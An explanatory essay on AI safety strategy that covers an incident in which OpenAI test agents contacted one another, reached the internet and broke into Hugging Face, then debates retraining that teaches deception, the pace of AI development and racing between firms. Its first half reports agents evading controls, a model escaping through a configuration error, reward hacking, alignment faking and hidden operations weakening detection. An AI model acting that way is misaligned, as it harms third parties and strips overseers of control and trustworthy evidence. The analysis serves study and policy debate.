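The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. METR had already documented dozens of others across all the major AI companies. Investigators would ask what drove the model to misbehave and how its training produced that motivation. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct or at least review these investigations. The company commissioning an investigation would still have to let investigators follow the evidence outside the dates it chose.

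### The developer repairs it before the next larger step

OpenAI had a chance to stop the July attack a week before it happened. On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents knocked out an internal service. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The team did not know why the service had failed, so its repairs did not address the agents' behaviour. The company then resumed its tests, and by 8 July the agents had found new ways to contact one another and reach the internet.

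OpenAI already monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal programming work, but not in these evaluations. It had also switched off the safeguards meant for public products, because the test was supposed to show the most that the models could do. The controls it added after its long-running model posted to GitHub did not cover the test either.

OpenAI later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. It also found that, in a similar test, models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when given the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. Both results suggest that the attack was preventable. But the estimate for the monitors may be too favourable, because OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitoring of this kind of behaviour.

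After the attack, OpenAI put repairs ahead of its next large training run. Anthropic reacted faster once it knew it had a problem, and suspended all its cyber evaluations on the day it found signs of possible internet access.

A developer may also believe it has repaired a model when it has only taught the model to pass a test. Suppose half of the models a developer might produce are misaligned, and its test misses 10% of those but never fails an aligned one. Out of 1,000 candidates, 500 aligned models and 50 misaligned ones pass, so 9% of the passing models are misaligned. If nine in ten candidates are misaligned, 100 aligned models and 90 misaligned ones pass, and the figure rises to 47%. The test has the same error rates in both cases, but passing it gives much less assurance when the training method is poor. A developer that has to try many times before a model passes should therefore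 trust the result less, because the failures suggest most of its candidates are misaligned.

This calculation assumes that the developer discards every model that fails. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, compares this with using the test as part of training. In its example, one model in ten is aligned, and the test correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. If the developer discards each failure and starts again with a new idea until a model passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned. The developer could instead penalise a model during training whenever it fails the test. If a small change is enough to get a misaligned model through, the chance probably stays near 10%, because training will mostly turn detectable misalignment into misalignment that the test misses.

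Actual retraining probably falls in between. In the first example, the test catches 450 of the 1,000 candidates. If retraining repairs 300 of these and merely teaches the other 150 to pass, all 1,000 models now pass, but 200 of them (20%) are misaligned. That is more than twice the share that would have remained if the developer had discarded its failures. Wentworth considers this one of the most likely routes to disaster, in which a company sees the warning signs and trains them away without removing the cause. The bumpers approach is meant to avoid this by making researchers look for the cause before they retrain.

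Discarding models has weaknesses besides its cost. A commenter on the Alignment Forum essay points out that the developer's ideas will tend to succeed or fail together. Many of them may work if alignment is easy, but if it is hard, another attempt will probably produce another misaligned model. The essay also concedes that a weak test cannot make up for a bad method. If 1% of models are aligned, and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a passing model has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

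A reply called *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* disputes the sharp distinction between training and testing. Ordinary training rewards many things that are somewhat correlated with alignment, so a developer cannot keep every useful signal out of it. But the signals it does keep out affect how well it can measure alignment afterwards. This matters for OpenAI's latest repairs, which include training tasks that reward a model for asking for help or stopping when a task is impossible. OpenAI will need tests that look quite different from those tasks to find out whether the model has learned to stop or only to recognise them.

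### The repair holds for stronger models

Yudkowsky doubts that fixes will keep working as models get stronger. He argues that developers can safely train and correct a model only while its failures are harmless, so any alignment they achieve has to carry over to conditions in which they could not have trained it. He expects stronger models to have problems that weaker ones didn't, and some old problems to return after they are first fixed.

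Yudkowsky's main example is a model that deliberately appears more aligned than it is. Weak models cannot do this well, but strong enough ones could. If deception appears about midway through the sequence of alignment problems, roughly half of them will first appear when a model's behaviour is no longer good evidence of its aims. Yudkowsky accepts that researchers could provoke some of the later problems early and study them in the laboratory. But they would have to predict all the dangerous ones and produce each in a form whose solution also works on the real problem.

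Christiano thinks that this exaggerates the leap. Developers continue training a model as its capability rises and can correct it along the way, rather than training a weak model and suddenly applying the result to a vastly stronger one. He also thinks researchers can study deception before it becomes dangerous. If they solve it, they will be able to see and work on the remaining problems, which will hardly matter if deception remains unsolved. He expects AI systems to speed up alignment research considerably before they become catastrophically dangerous.

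His point about deception is persuasive, but it means success depends heavily on one piece of research. Developers would also need to know that they had succeeded, and a model that had become better at deceiving them could look much like one that had stopped trying. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, an October 2025 response to Wentworth, asks whether developers could start with a fairly powerful AI that mostly accepts correction and carefully improve it until it does so fully. Its author is somewhat sympathetic to the idea but thinks trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail.

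The Hugging Face incident gives some support to both Yudkowsky and Christiano. According to Cotra, the typical reward hack known six months earlier involved a single agent that altered a test or looked up an answer. OpenAI believes that the agents' unauthorised communication grew out of training that taught them to cooperate when permitted. A new ability therefore brought a new kind of failure, much as Yudkowsky would expect, and fixes designed for single agents did not prevent it. But the failure was one that people could survive and study, as Christiano had predicted.

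It is too early to say whether OpenAI's repairs will last. Axios reports that researchers do not think better security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Stricter security did not stop the research model from reaching the internet in September. The model got out through a configuration error, so its escape does not prove that the alignment work after July had failed. OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble the last one.

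Cotra is more worried that the next incident may not be visible. The agents in July made little effort to hide from people, and she thinks they could easily have hidden if they had been concerned about human investigators. Within six months, she thinks, frontier agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Such an operation could bring stronger models under its influence and weaken the systems that might detect it. She describes the July attack as more than halfway to a full AI takeover and fears it may be the last clear warning.

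She made this personal judgement soon after an investigation that had surprised her. One reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete a task and found communication and concealment useful for it. Their motives would then be less sinister, but the next incident would not be much easier to detect, because agents with an ordinary task can also have reasons to hide what they are doing.

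The incidents did change minds. In 2023, Dario Amodei saw little sense in slowing AI development, when he thought models were too weak to act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception. Business Standard reports that by September 2026 he considered the situation "totally different", partly because current systems provided much more evidence about how they fail. Yudkowsky's central point still holds, since no number of smaller failures can prove that a fix will work on the first model able to do irreparable damage. But the claim that developers cannot learn anything useful beforehand looks wrong after 2026. Christiano's worry about institutions has held up best. OpenAI's staff saw the warning signs in May and Anthropic had the evidence in its records from April, yet neither company acted until other people's systems had been broken into.

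## How fast should AI development go if delay has costs too?

While a developer waits for safer AI, people go without the benefits a better system would bring, such as new medicines or higher incomes. This loss is easiest to weigh if one decision-maker controls all frontier development and so has no rivals.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year of delay forgoes 1 unit of benefit and a catastrophe would destroy 100 units. Launching a new system today carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, and a year of safety work would cut that to 3%. The expected loss would fall from 5 units to 3, which is more than the 1 unit forgone, so the first year of delay is worthwhile. A second year would cut the risk only to 2.5%, saving half a unit but forgoing another full unit, so the decision-maker should launch after one year and accept the remaining 3% risk.

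The rule is to wait another year whenever the fall in risk over that year, multiplied by the harm a catastrophe would cause, exceeds the benefit lost by waiting. The decision therefore depends on how fast the risk is falling rather than how high it is. A 3% risk that will fall to 1% next year is a good reason to wait. If the risk is 30% and no amount of work can reduce it, it may be best never to launch, but waiting a year before launching would not help.

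A decision-maker who looks only one year ahead can still launch too early. Suppose a third year of work would produce a breakthrough and cut the risk from 2.5% to 0.5%. Waiting all three years would then mean losing 3 units to delay and an expected 0.5 units to the remaining risk. That total of 3.5 is less than the 4 units lost by launching after one year, so the second year is worth waiting through after all.

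Economists and philosophers have done several more detailed versions of this calculation. Their answers differ widely, mostly because they disagree about the harm and the good that waiting would do.

### Growth against extinction

*The AI Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Jones (2024), asks how long a society should keep using an AI technology that makes it richer every year but might also wipe it out. In the model, society chooses only T, the number of years to run the technology. If AI raises consumption at a rate g and carries a constant extinction risk δ each year, then after T years consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that anyone is still alive is e^(−δT).

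Another year of AI development raises consumption by a proportion g but carries a probability δ of losing everything. The planner should continue until v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them relative to staying alive, so v(c) rises and eventually more growth is not worth the risk.

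How soon the planner stops AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI raises consumption by 8% a year, the extinction risk is 1% a year, and a year of life is initially worth five years of consumption. The planner stops when a year of life is worth eight years of consumption. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, the planner runs AI for 37.5 years. People end up 20 times richer if they survive, but the total risk of extinction is 31%. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the planner stops after about five years, with consumption up by half and a total risk of about 5%. At a yearly risk of 2%, the planner would not start in either case.

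In the second case, wellbeing can never rise more than a fifth above its starting level, however rich people become. Even unlimited wealth would then justify at most a one-in-six chance of extinction. Jones's planner accepts much more danger if AI also reduces mortality, because people are then trading a risk of death from AI against a risk of death from disease.

Jones treats the yearly risk as known and constant, so his planner learns nothing from a pause. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to allow for safety progress during a pause. In August 2025, Houlden reported that an error in his code had made it choose the best of the nearby options instead of the best overall, much like the decision-maker who looks only one year ahead. With the error corrected, pausing was worthwhile in some cases in the model.

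### Learning by waiting and learning by use

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider a planner who does not know whether a new technology is dangerous but learns more over time. Each sector of the economy can switch to it from an older technology that improves more slowly. If the new technology causes a disaster, some of the sectors that adopted it may be unable to switch back.

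Under the condition in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024), a sector should adopt the technology once the extra output it would gain today exceeds μ × λ × η × K. Here μ is the probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly chance of a disaster if it is, η is the chance that the sector cannot then switch back, and K is what the sector would lose in that case.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a sector would gain 2 units a year from adoption, and that μ is 20%, λ is 10%, η is 50% and K is 300. The expected loss is 3 units a year, so the sector should wait. After five years without a disaster, the planner can lower μ to about 13%. The expected loss then falls to just under 2 units a year, so the sector should adopt. A sector with only 100 units to lose could have adopted at once. Adoption across the economy is therefore gradual, and it typically starts slowly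 and speeds up.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. If the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, being stuck with a fast-improving technology causes more harm each year. Private firms adopt too quickly when they do not bear all of this damage. Applying the same rule to every sector helps but is generally not enough, because a mistake does far more harm in some sectors than in others.

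The main doubt about this model concerns its assumption that the planner becomes more confident merely because time passes. Five years without visible harm are much weaker evidence of safety if hardly anyone was using the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, instead assumes that regulators learn about harms by watching people use AI. Faster adoption is then generally better because it reveals problems sooner. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation, disrupted education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to assess without real use.

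Another invented example shows how much this choice of assumption matters. Over the next 11 years, a new AI system will yield 1 unit a year if it is benign and lose 3 units a year if it is harmful. The chance that it is harmful is 30%, so its expected value is −0.2 units a year. If a year of study would reveal which kind it is, the planner should study it first. This gives a 70% chance of ten good years, for an expected value of 7 units.

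If a year of use is the only way to learn whether the system is harmful, the planner should release it at once and withdraw it if it is. This plan has an expected value of 6.8 units, nearly as much as studying the system first. But if nobody can withdraw the system after release, the planner can't act on what that year reveals. Using it for all 11 years has an expected value of −2.2 units, so the planner should not release it at all.

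Gans's argument is therefore strong for harms that appear gradually and can be corrected, but weak for harms that kill people or spread before anyone can respond. Developers can also learn a lot from limited internal use, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, without exposing the public to all of the risk.

### The danger of standing still

Jones's planner can escape the danger by stopping. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that a society that has already built a dangerous technology remains exposed to it after development stops, and may never reach the inventions that would protect it. Growth can also make people safer because richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Risk may therefore rise at first and fall later, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

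The simplest part of the argument is that faster growth shortens the time society spends at dangerous levels of technology. A level with a hazard of h a year adds about h × t to the total hazard if society spends t years there. Suppose society must pass through two stages before it reaches safety, one with a hazard of 0.2% a year and the other with 1% a year. If it spends ten years in each, the hazards add up to 12%. At twice the speed, it spends five years in each, and the total is 6%. These numbers are invented, but they show why Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is usually above zero and could be high.

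The calculation changes if danger comes from progress itself as well as from the passage of time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies this distinction to frontier AI. A deployed model poses some danger every month it is in use, while the danger of training a stronger model depends on how far its abilities advance. Slowing down adds months of the first danger and leaves the second unchanged, unless developers use the time to make the next model safer.

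Suppose each of the two stages in the invented example also begins with a risky advance that adds 3 percentage points to the total hazard. The total is then 18% on the slow path and 12% on the fast one. But if going twice as fast halves the time for testing and doubles the hazard of each advance, the fast path also totals 18%, and any further loss of care would make it more dangerous than the slow path.

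The growth argument has a serious limit when it is applied to AI alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 version concerned acceleration across all sectors, which would also speed up protective technology. A developer that accelerates only its most capable models speeds up the source of the danger, and gets the same benefit only if those models improve protection just as quickly. One commenter on an earlier draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), also doubted that wealth makes societies cautious, arguing that fear of rivals can lead to dangerous spending at any level of income.

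### Bostrom's surgery

The best-known recent case for going fairly fast is *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects that superintelligence could prevent most such deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. He considers only the interests of people who are already alive.

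Bostrom first compares an immediate launch with no launch at all. People now have an average remaining life expectancy of about 40 years. If medicine kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, it would be about 1,400 years. A launch with probability x of killing everyone therefore increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means x must be below about 97%. This result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

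The choice of when to launch is more informative, because waiting can reduce the risk. On Bostrom's assumptions, living people should wait as long as the risk is falling by more than m₀(1 − P) − m₁ a year. P is the current risk that the launch ends in catastrophe, m₀ is today's yearly death rate of 1 in 40, and m₁ is the later rate of 1 in 1,400. At a risk of 20%, they should wait only if the risk is falling by more than about 1.9 percentage points a year. This is the same kind of rule as in the opening example, with deaths before the launch as the harm from delay.

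Bostrom calculates how long to wait for different starting levels of risk and rates of safety progress. A rate of 10% means that each year of work removes a tenth of the remaining risk.

| Yearly safety progress | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
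| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Launching early is usually better when safety progress is very slow, because waiting reduces the risk so little. When progress is very fast, the risk becomes small within a year or two. The longest waits are mostly at rates of progress between these two. A short wait can still end in a risky launch. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the launch date under the rule is eight months away, when the risk is still almost 19%. Progress of 50% a year makes the wait much longer but reduces the risk at launch to about 3%.

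Bostrom then adds three assumptions, one at a time. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to 11.3 if people discount the future by 3% a year. It falls to 6.7 years if life after a successful launch is also twice as good. It rises again to 8.4 years if people also value each extra year of life less than the one before.

His practical advice is to move quickly towards a very capable system and pause before deploying it fully. Researchers could then test the real system instead of guessing from weaker ones, and he expects a burst of safety progress at that point. In one scenario, full AI is five years away and risk falls by 5% a year until it arrives. Risk then falls at 70% a year for about four months, at 25% for a further year, and more slowly after that. The best pause is about nine months if the risk started at 20%, and about 16 months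 if it started at 50%. A planner who could also choose when the system arrives would do better, at either level of risk, to skip the five years and then pause for 16 months.

Bostrom also considers a planner who does not know how dangerous the system is but can test it during the pause. The planner should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch by a year and a half and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it brings the launch forward by about two years, while the risk rises slightly. Testing does not help in this way if the decision-maker would launch regardless of the results.

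The late pause works only if a developer can safely contain a very dangerous system while researchers study it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which shows that a system can do serious harm before anyone decides to launch it. Bostrom accounts for some extra danger in this period by assuming that the general death rate rises, which shortens the best pause. But if the danger comes from the paused system itself, it would be better to pause before that system exists.

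In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. This reading is not entirely fair, since many of Bostrom's calculations favour waiting, and Bostrom emphasises that a full answer would have to include considerations he leaves out. But the largest of these, the interests of future generations, could easily reverse his conclusion.

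### Whose lives count, and when

Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity will last another ten million years if it survives the arrival of superintelligence. Someone who gives every future generation equal weight loses one ten-millionth of the benefit by waiting a year. The wait is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.00001 percentage points. In Bostrom's analysis, which considers people alive today, the threshold is about 1.9 points when the risk is 20%. Bostrom showed in 2003 that if we weigh all generations equally, very long delays could be best if they made extinction less likely.

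Even someone who takes this view would not wait forever, because something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the safety gained by waiting against this background risk. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, another year of waiting must lower the AI risk by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few percent. He also found that selfish people who care about their own survival should accept more risk, so those who control AI may prefer to launch it earlier than humanity as a whole should want.

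One defence of considering only living people is that governments mostly do so already, because voters rarely give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. This explains why a government might follow Bostrom's calculation, but it gives little reason to think the calculation is right. Living people also have different interests, since someone who is old or seriously ill has more to gain from an early launch than a healthy 20-year-old. Bostrom notes that giving priority to the worst off would favour going faster.

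Discounting makes a similar difference. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit a century away is worth about 5% of its full value. If living people discount at that rate, the highest risk they should accept in Bostrom's simplest comparison falls from 97% to about 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are too distant to count for much. Someone who counts all future generations but discounts them by 1% a year values the whole future about as much as 100 years at present value. A year's delay then loses about 1% of the benefit, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by at least roughly one percentage point.

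Discounting makes the people alive today in Bostrom's model more cautious, and makes someone who cares about the distant future less cautious. But even in that model, a higher discount rate can favour an earlier launch if life after the launch is much better than life now, because impatient people want that life sooner.

### An extra year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) claims that time is very valuable now. He thinks that if slowing down gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and they spent it on alignment, they "could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". He gives no figures, but we can calculate how fast safety research would have to progress for this to be true.

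If "greatly reduce" means halving the risk, safety work would have to remove 29% of the remaining risk each year over two extra years, or 50% in a single extra year. Cutting the risk by nine-tenths would require removing 68% a year over two years, or 90% in one. At 10% a year, two extra years would only lower a 20% risk to about 16%, which few people would call a great reduction. Amodei is therefore assuming progress close to or above the higher rates in Bostrom's table.

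A delay can be worthwhile even if Amodei is too optimistic. At a 20% risk, safety progress of a little above 10% a year would justify waiting a year even if only people alive today count, as in Bostrom's analysis. Slower progress would be enough for someone who also gives weight to future generations, but it would leave much more risk at the end of the delay.

Amodei is optimistic because researchers can learn much more from current models than from those of 2023. He would spend the time on alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), more testing and doing the work more carefully, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. His reasoning is plausible, and the repairs of 2026 show that researchers can learn quickly from capable models. But researchers cannot tell from a month of successful repairs how much the chance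 of catastrophe has fallen.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers a scenario that runs from the first AI that can fully automate software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at nearly every mental task. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan calculates what a developer would need to do to keep the hazard near 1% a month while finishing no more than 12 months late. Without further safety work, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times that limit, so safety research would have to halve it nearly six times.

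Gan's central estimate is that each halving takes 2.9 months if the developer puts all of its computation into safety research. The two promises can both hold only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as that, or one halving about every five months. In practice, research has to be somewhat more productive, because the developer also needs computation to build the models.

Gan proposes that the developer do only safety research at first and then follow its original development path. This works because the available computation doubles every six months. After a year the developer has four times as much, so it can follow the original path with an eighth of its computation instead of half, and use much of the rest to continue safety research. At the lowest productivity that lets the developer keep both promises under this plan, the total risk falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of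 the value they would have received over five years.

This would be a large reduction, but Gan took the scenario's numbers from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, because nobody has measured how much safety research reduces catastrophic risk. The result also assumes that safety knowledge from weaker models will keep working on stronger ones. If much of it stops working, the developer needs more time or more productive research.

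Some of Amodei's critics accept that extra time would help but doubt that a year or two would be enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", while still rejecting a pause. This is a stronger claim than saying that extra time would help, since cutting a risk from 40% to 10% is a large reduction but does not make the risk small. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that careful work and moderate caution will be enough without arguing for it.

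It is also unclear where the extra year would come from. Amodei's follow-up proposes a 60-to-90-day waiting period, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months, if developers applied it to every improvement from January 2027. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day trial period would delay such AI by about four weeks if it stayed in force throughout. Both estimates are very uncertain, but even the longer waiting period would probably provide less than half of the first extra year.

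## How does competition change the choice between speed and safety?

The planners in those calculations had no rivals. A developer with competitors can lose its market by waiting, and its caution may do little good if a less careful company builds the dangerous system instead.

### A race between two firms

In an example with invented numbers, two firms compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses to be fast or cautious. A fast firm beats a cautious one 80% of the time, and if both make the same choice, each wins half the time. A fast winner has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a cautious winner has a 2% chance. If there is a disaster, each firm loses 100, whoever caused it, but the winner keeps its prize.

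If two firms are both cautious, each expects 50 from the prize and loses 2 to the risk of disaster, which leaves 48. If one of them speeds up, its expected prize rises to 80 and the chance of disaster rises to 8.4%, so it expects 71.6 overall and its rival expects 11.6. The rival does better to speed up as well, and each then expects 40. Each firm therefore prefers speed whatever the other does, though both would do better if both were cautious.

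| Choices | Chance of disaster | Payoffs if disaster costs each firm 100 | Payoffs if it costs each firm 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 2% | 48 each | 30 each |
| One fast, one cautious | 8.4% | Fast 71.6, cautious 11.6 | Fast −4, cautious −64 |
| Both fast | 10% | 40 each | −50 each |

The extra 30 that a firm expects to win by speeding up comes entirely from its rival, so the two firms together gain nothing. The firm also ignores the danger it adds for its rival. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates these two effects, along with ordinary impatience, in a model of companies racing through a period of very fast AI progress. Neither firm in the game counts the harm to the public, and counting it would strengthen the case for caution.

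At a disaster cost of 1,000, mutual caution becomes stable, because a firm with a cautious rival gets 30 by staying cautious and loses 4 by racing. But mutual racing is stable too, because a firm with a racing rival loses 50 by racing and 64 by being cautious. Each firm's best choice now depends on what it expects the other to do. Caution is the better choice if the firm thinks its rival is more than about 29% likely to be cautious. At a disaster cost of 600, that threshold rises to about 71%.

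Proof that a rival is keeping its word can therefore be enough to stop a race when both firms fear disaster. But if the loss from a disaster were 100, a firm that knew its rival was cautious would still gain 23.6 by cheating, so an agreement would need a penalty. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, for example, the fine would have to be more than about 47.

If the loss from a disaster exceeds 1,875, a firm should be cautious even if its rival races. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a similar pattern in a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in which two firms race forever when risk is low and never race when it is high. Fudenberg and Koh also find that a slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden.

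*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even an enormous shared catastrophe may not deter a race if the winner gains a large enough advantage. The two-firm game gives a similar result if we assume that a fast firm always beats a cautious one, because fear of disaster restrains a firm only if holding back makes disaster less likely. A firm with a fast rival now cannot reduce the 10% risk by holding back and would only give up its own chance of winning, so it races even if the loss from a disaster were a million.

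### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

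A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners, because the teams' skills usually differ too much for a small cut in safety to change the winner.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en),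 and teams choose total safety if that figure is above 1. More teams and more enmity therefore reduce safety.

If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take greater risks. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins. It chooses a safety level, or probability of avoiding disaster, of s = Δ/e (up to a maximum of 1), where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and e is the enmity between teams. Any more caution would tempt the runner-up to cut its own safety and overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the winner accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

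The table applies these formulas to invented values and gives the chance of disaster in each case.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team without this information settles on one level of safety for all situations, while a team that knows it is weak, or sees a rival close behind, has a reason to take more risk. More information generally makes the race more dangerous, but the last row shows an exception. When both enmity and the importance of skill are low, the race can be safer if teams know one another's capabilities than if each knows only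 its own.

Despite their apparent conflict, Armstrong and colleagues' result and Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden capabilities make it harder to slow down can both be true. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and cannot make agreements, so they have no use for information that would expose cheating, whereas companies that have agreed to slow down need it. An inspector could confirm that a rival has stopped training without revealing how good its latest model is. Companies could then check that the agreement is being kept without learning much of the information that makes the race more dangerous.

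*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every firm equally, because it gives them all a payoff of zero. In the model, the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions, although a company in third place can still lose control of its AI.

Some experimental evidence suggests that weaker competitors take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in a repeated race where unsafe moves brought faster progress but built up risk for the player who made them. The experimenters varied the maximum risk across three groups and found that falling behind led players to make unsafe choices. An idealised game is only weak evidence about a company with lawyers, a board and a reputation, but the result suggests watching the companies in second and third place as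 closely as the leader.

### When cheaper safety adds to the danger

Robert Trager and his colleagues study what happens when safety becomes cheaper. In their safety-performance models, a company divides its effort between making a system more capable and making it safer, and more capable systems are more dangerous. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) consider how subsidies for safety and the price of computation affect this choice. They call the cost of being safe the "safety tax".

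A lower safety tax gives a company more protection for the same effort. But the company can give up some of that protection to develop AI faster, and if its rivals do the same, the total risk can rise.

This can happen in the two-firm game. Suppose a disaster costs 1,000 and both firms are cautious, so the risk is 2%. A new safety method then cuts the risk by 60%, to 4% if the winner is fast and 0.8% if it is cautious. If both firms stay cautious, each now gets 42, but a firm that speeds up alone gets 46.4. Both therefore race. Compared with before the new method, the risk doubles from 2% to 4% and each firm's payoff falls from 30 to 10.

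If the method had only halved the risk, the firms could have stayed cautious and the danger would have fallen to 1%. If it had cut the risk by 90%, they would have raced, but the danger would still have fallen to 1%. In this example, safety research increases the danger only if it makes racing attractive but not as safe as caution was before. If the firms were already racing, as they do when a disaster costs 100, the 60% improvement would cut the risk from 10% to 4%. The result therefore supports combining safety research with limits on speed rather than doing less research.

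### What the companies did

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The winning team in *Racing to the Precipice* behaves much the same way, since it is only as cautious as its lead allows.

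Another Anthropic pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches, a technology blog, called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", which is a little harsh. A conditional promise is sensible when rival firms all fear disaster, because it protects a firm from being the only cautious one. But it achieves nothing until each firm can find out whether the others have met the condition.

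In July, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that eventually had 1,386 signatures. It warns that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed to help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate, and that he hoped they would start designing ways to do so before the government got involved.

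Common knowledge is valuable if each company would be cautious once it trusted the others to do the same. A letter cannot prove that they would, because companies in the first version of the game also prefer mutual caution, so they would sign it but still race.

On 12 September, the chief executives Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's first essay within nine hours of its publication. Kanchwala's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that Altman also backed independent auditors and shared standards, but insisted that pacing did not mean stopping innovation. Sacks then challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", Berkowitz reports.

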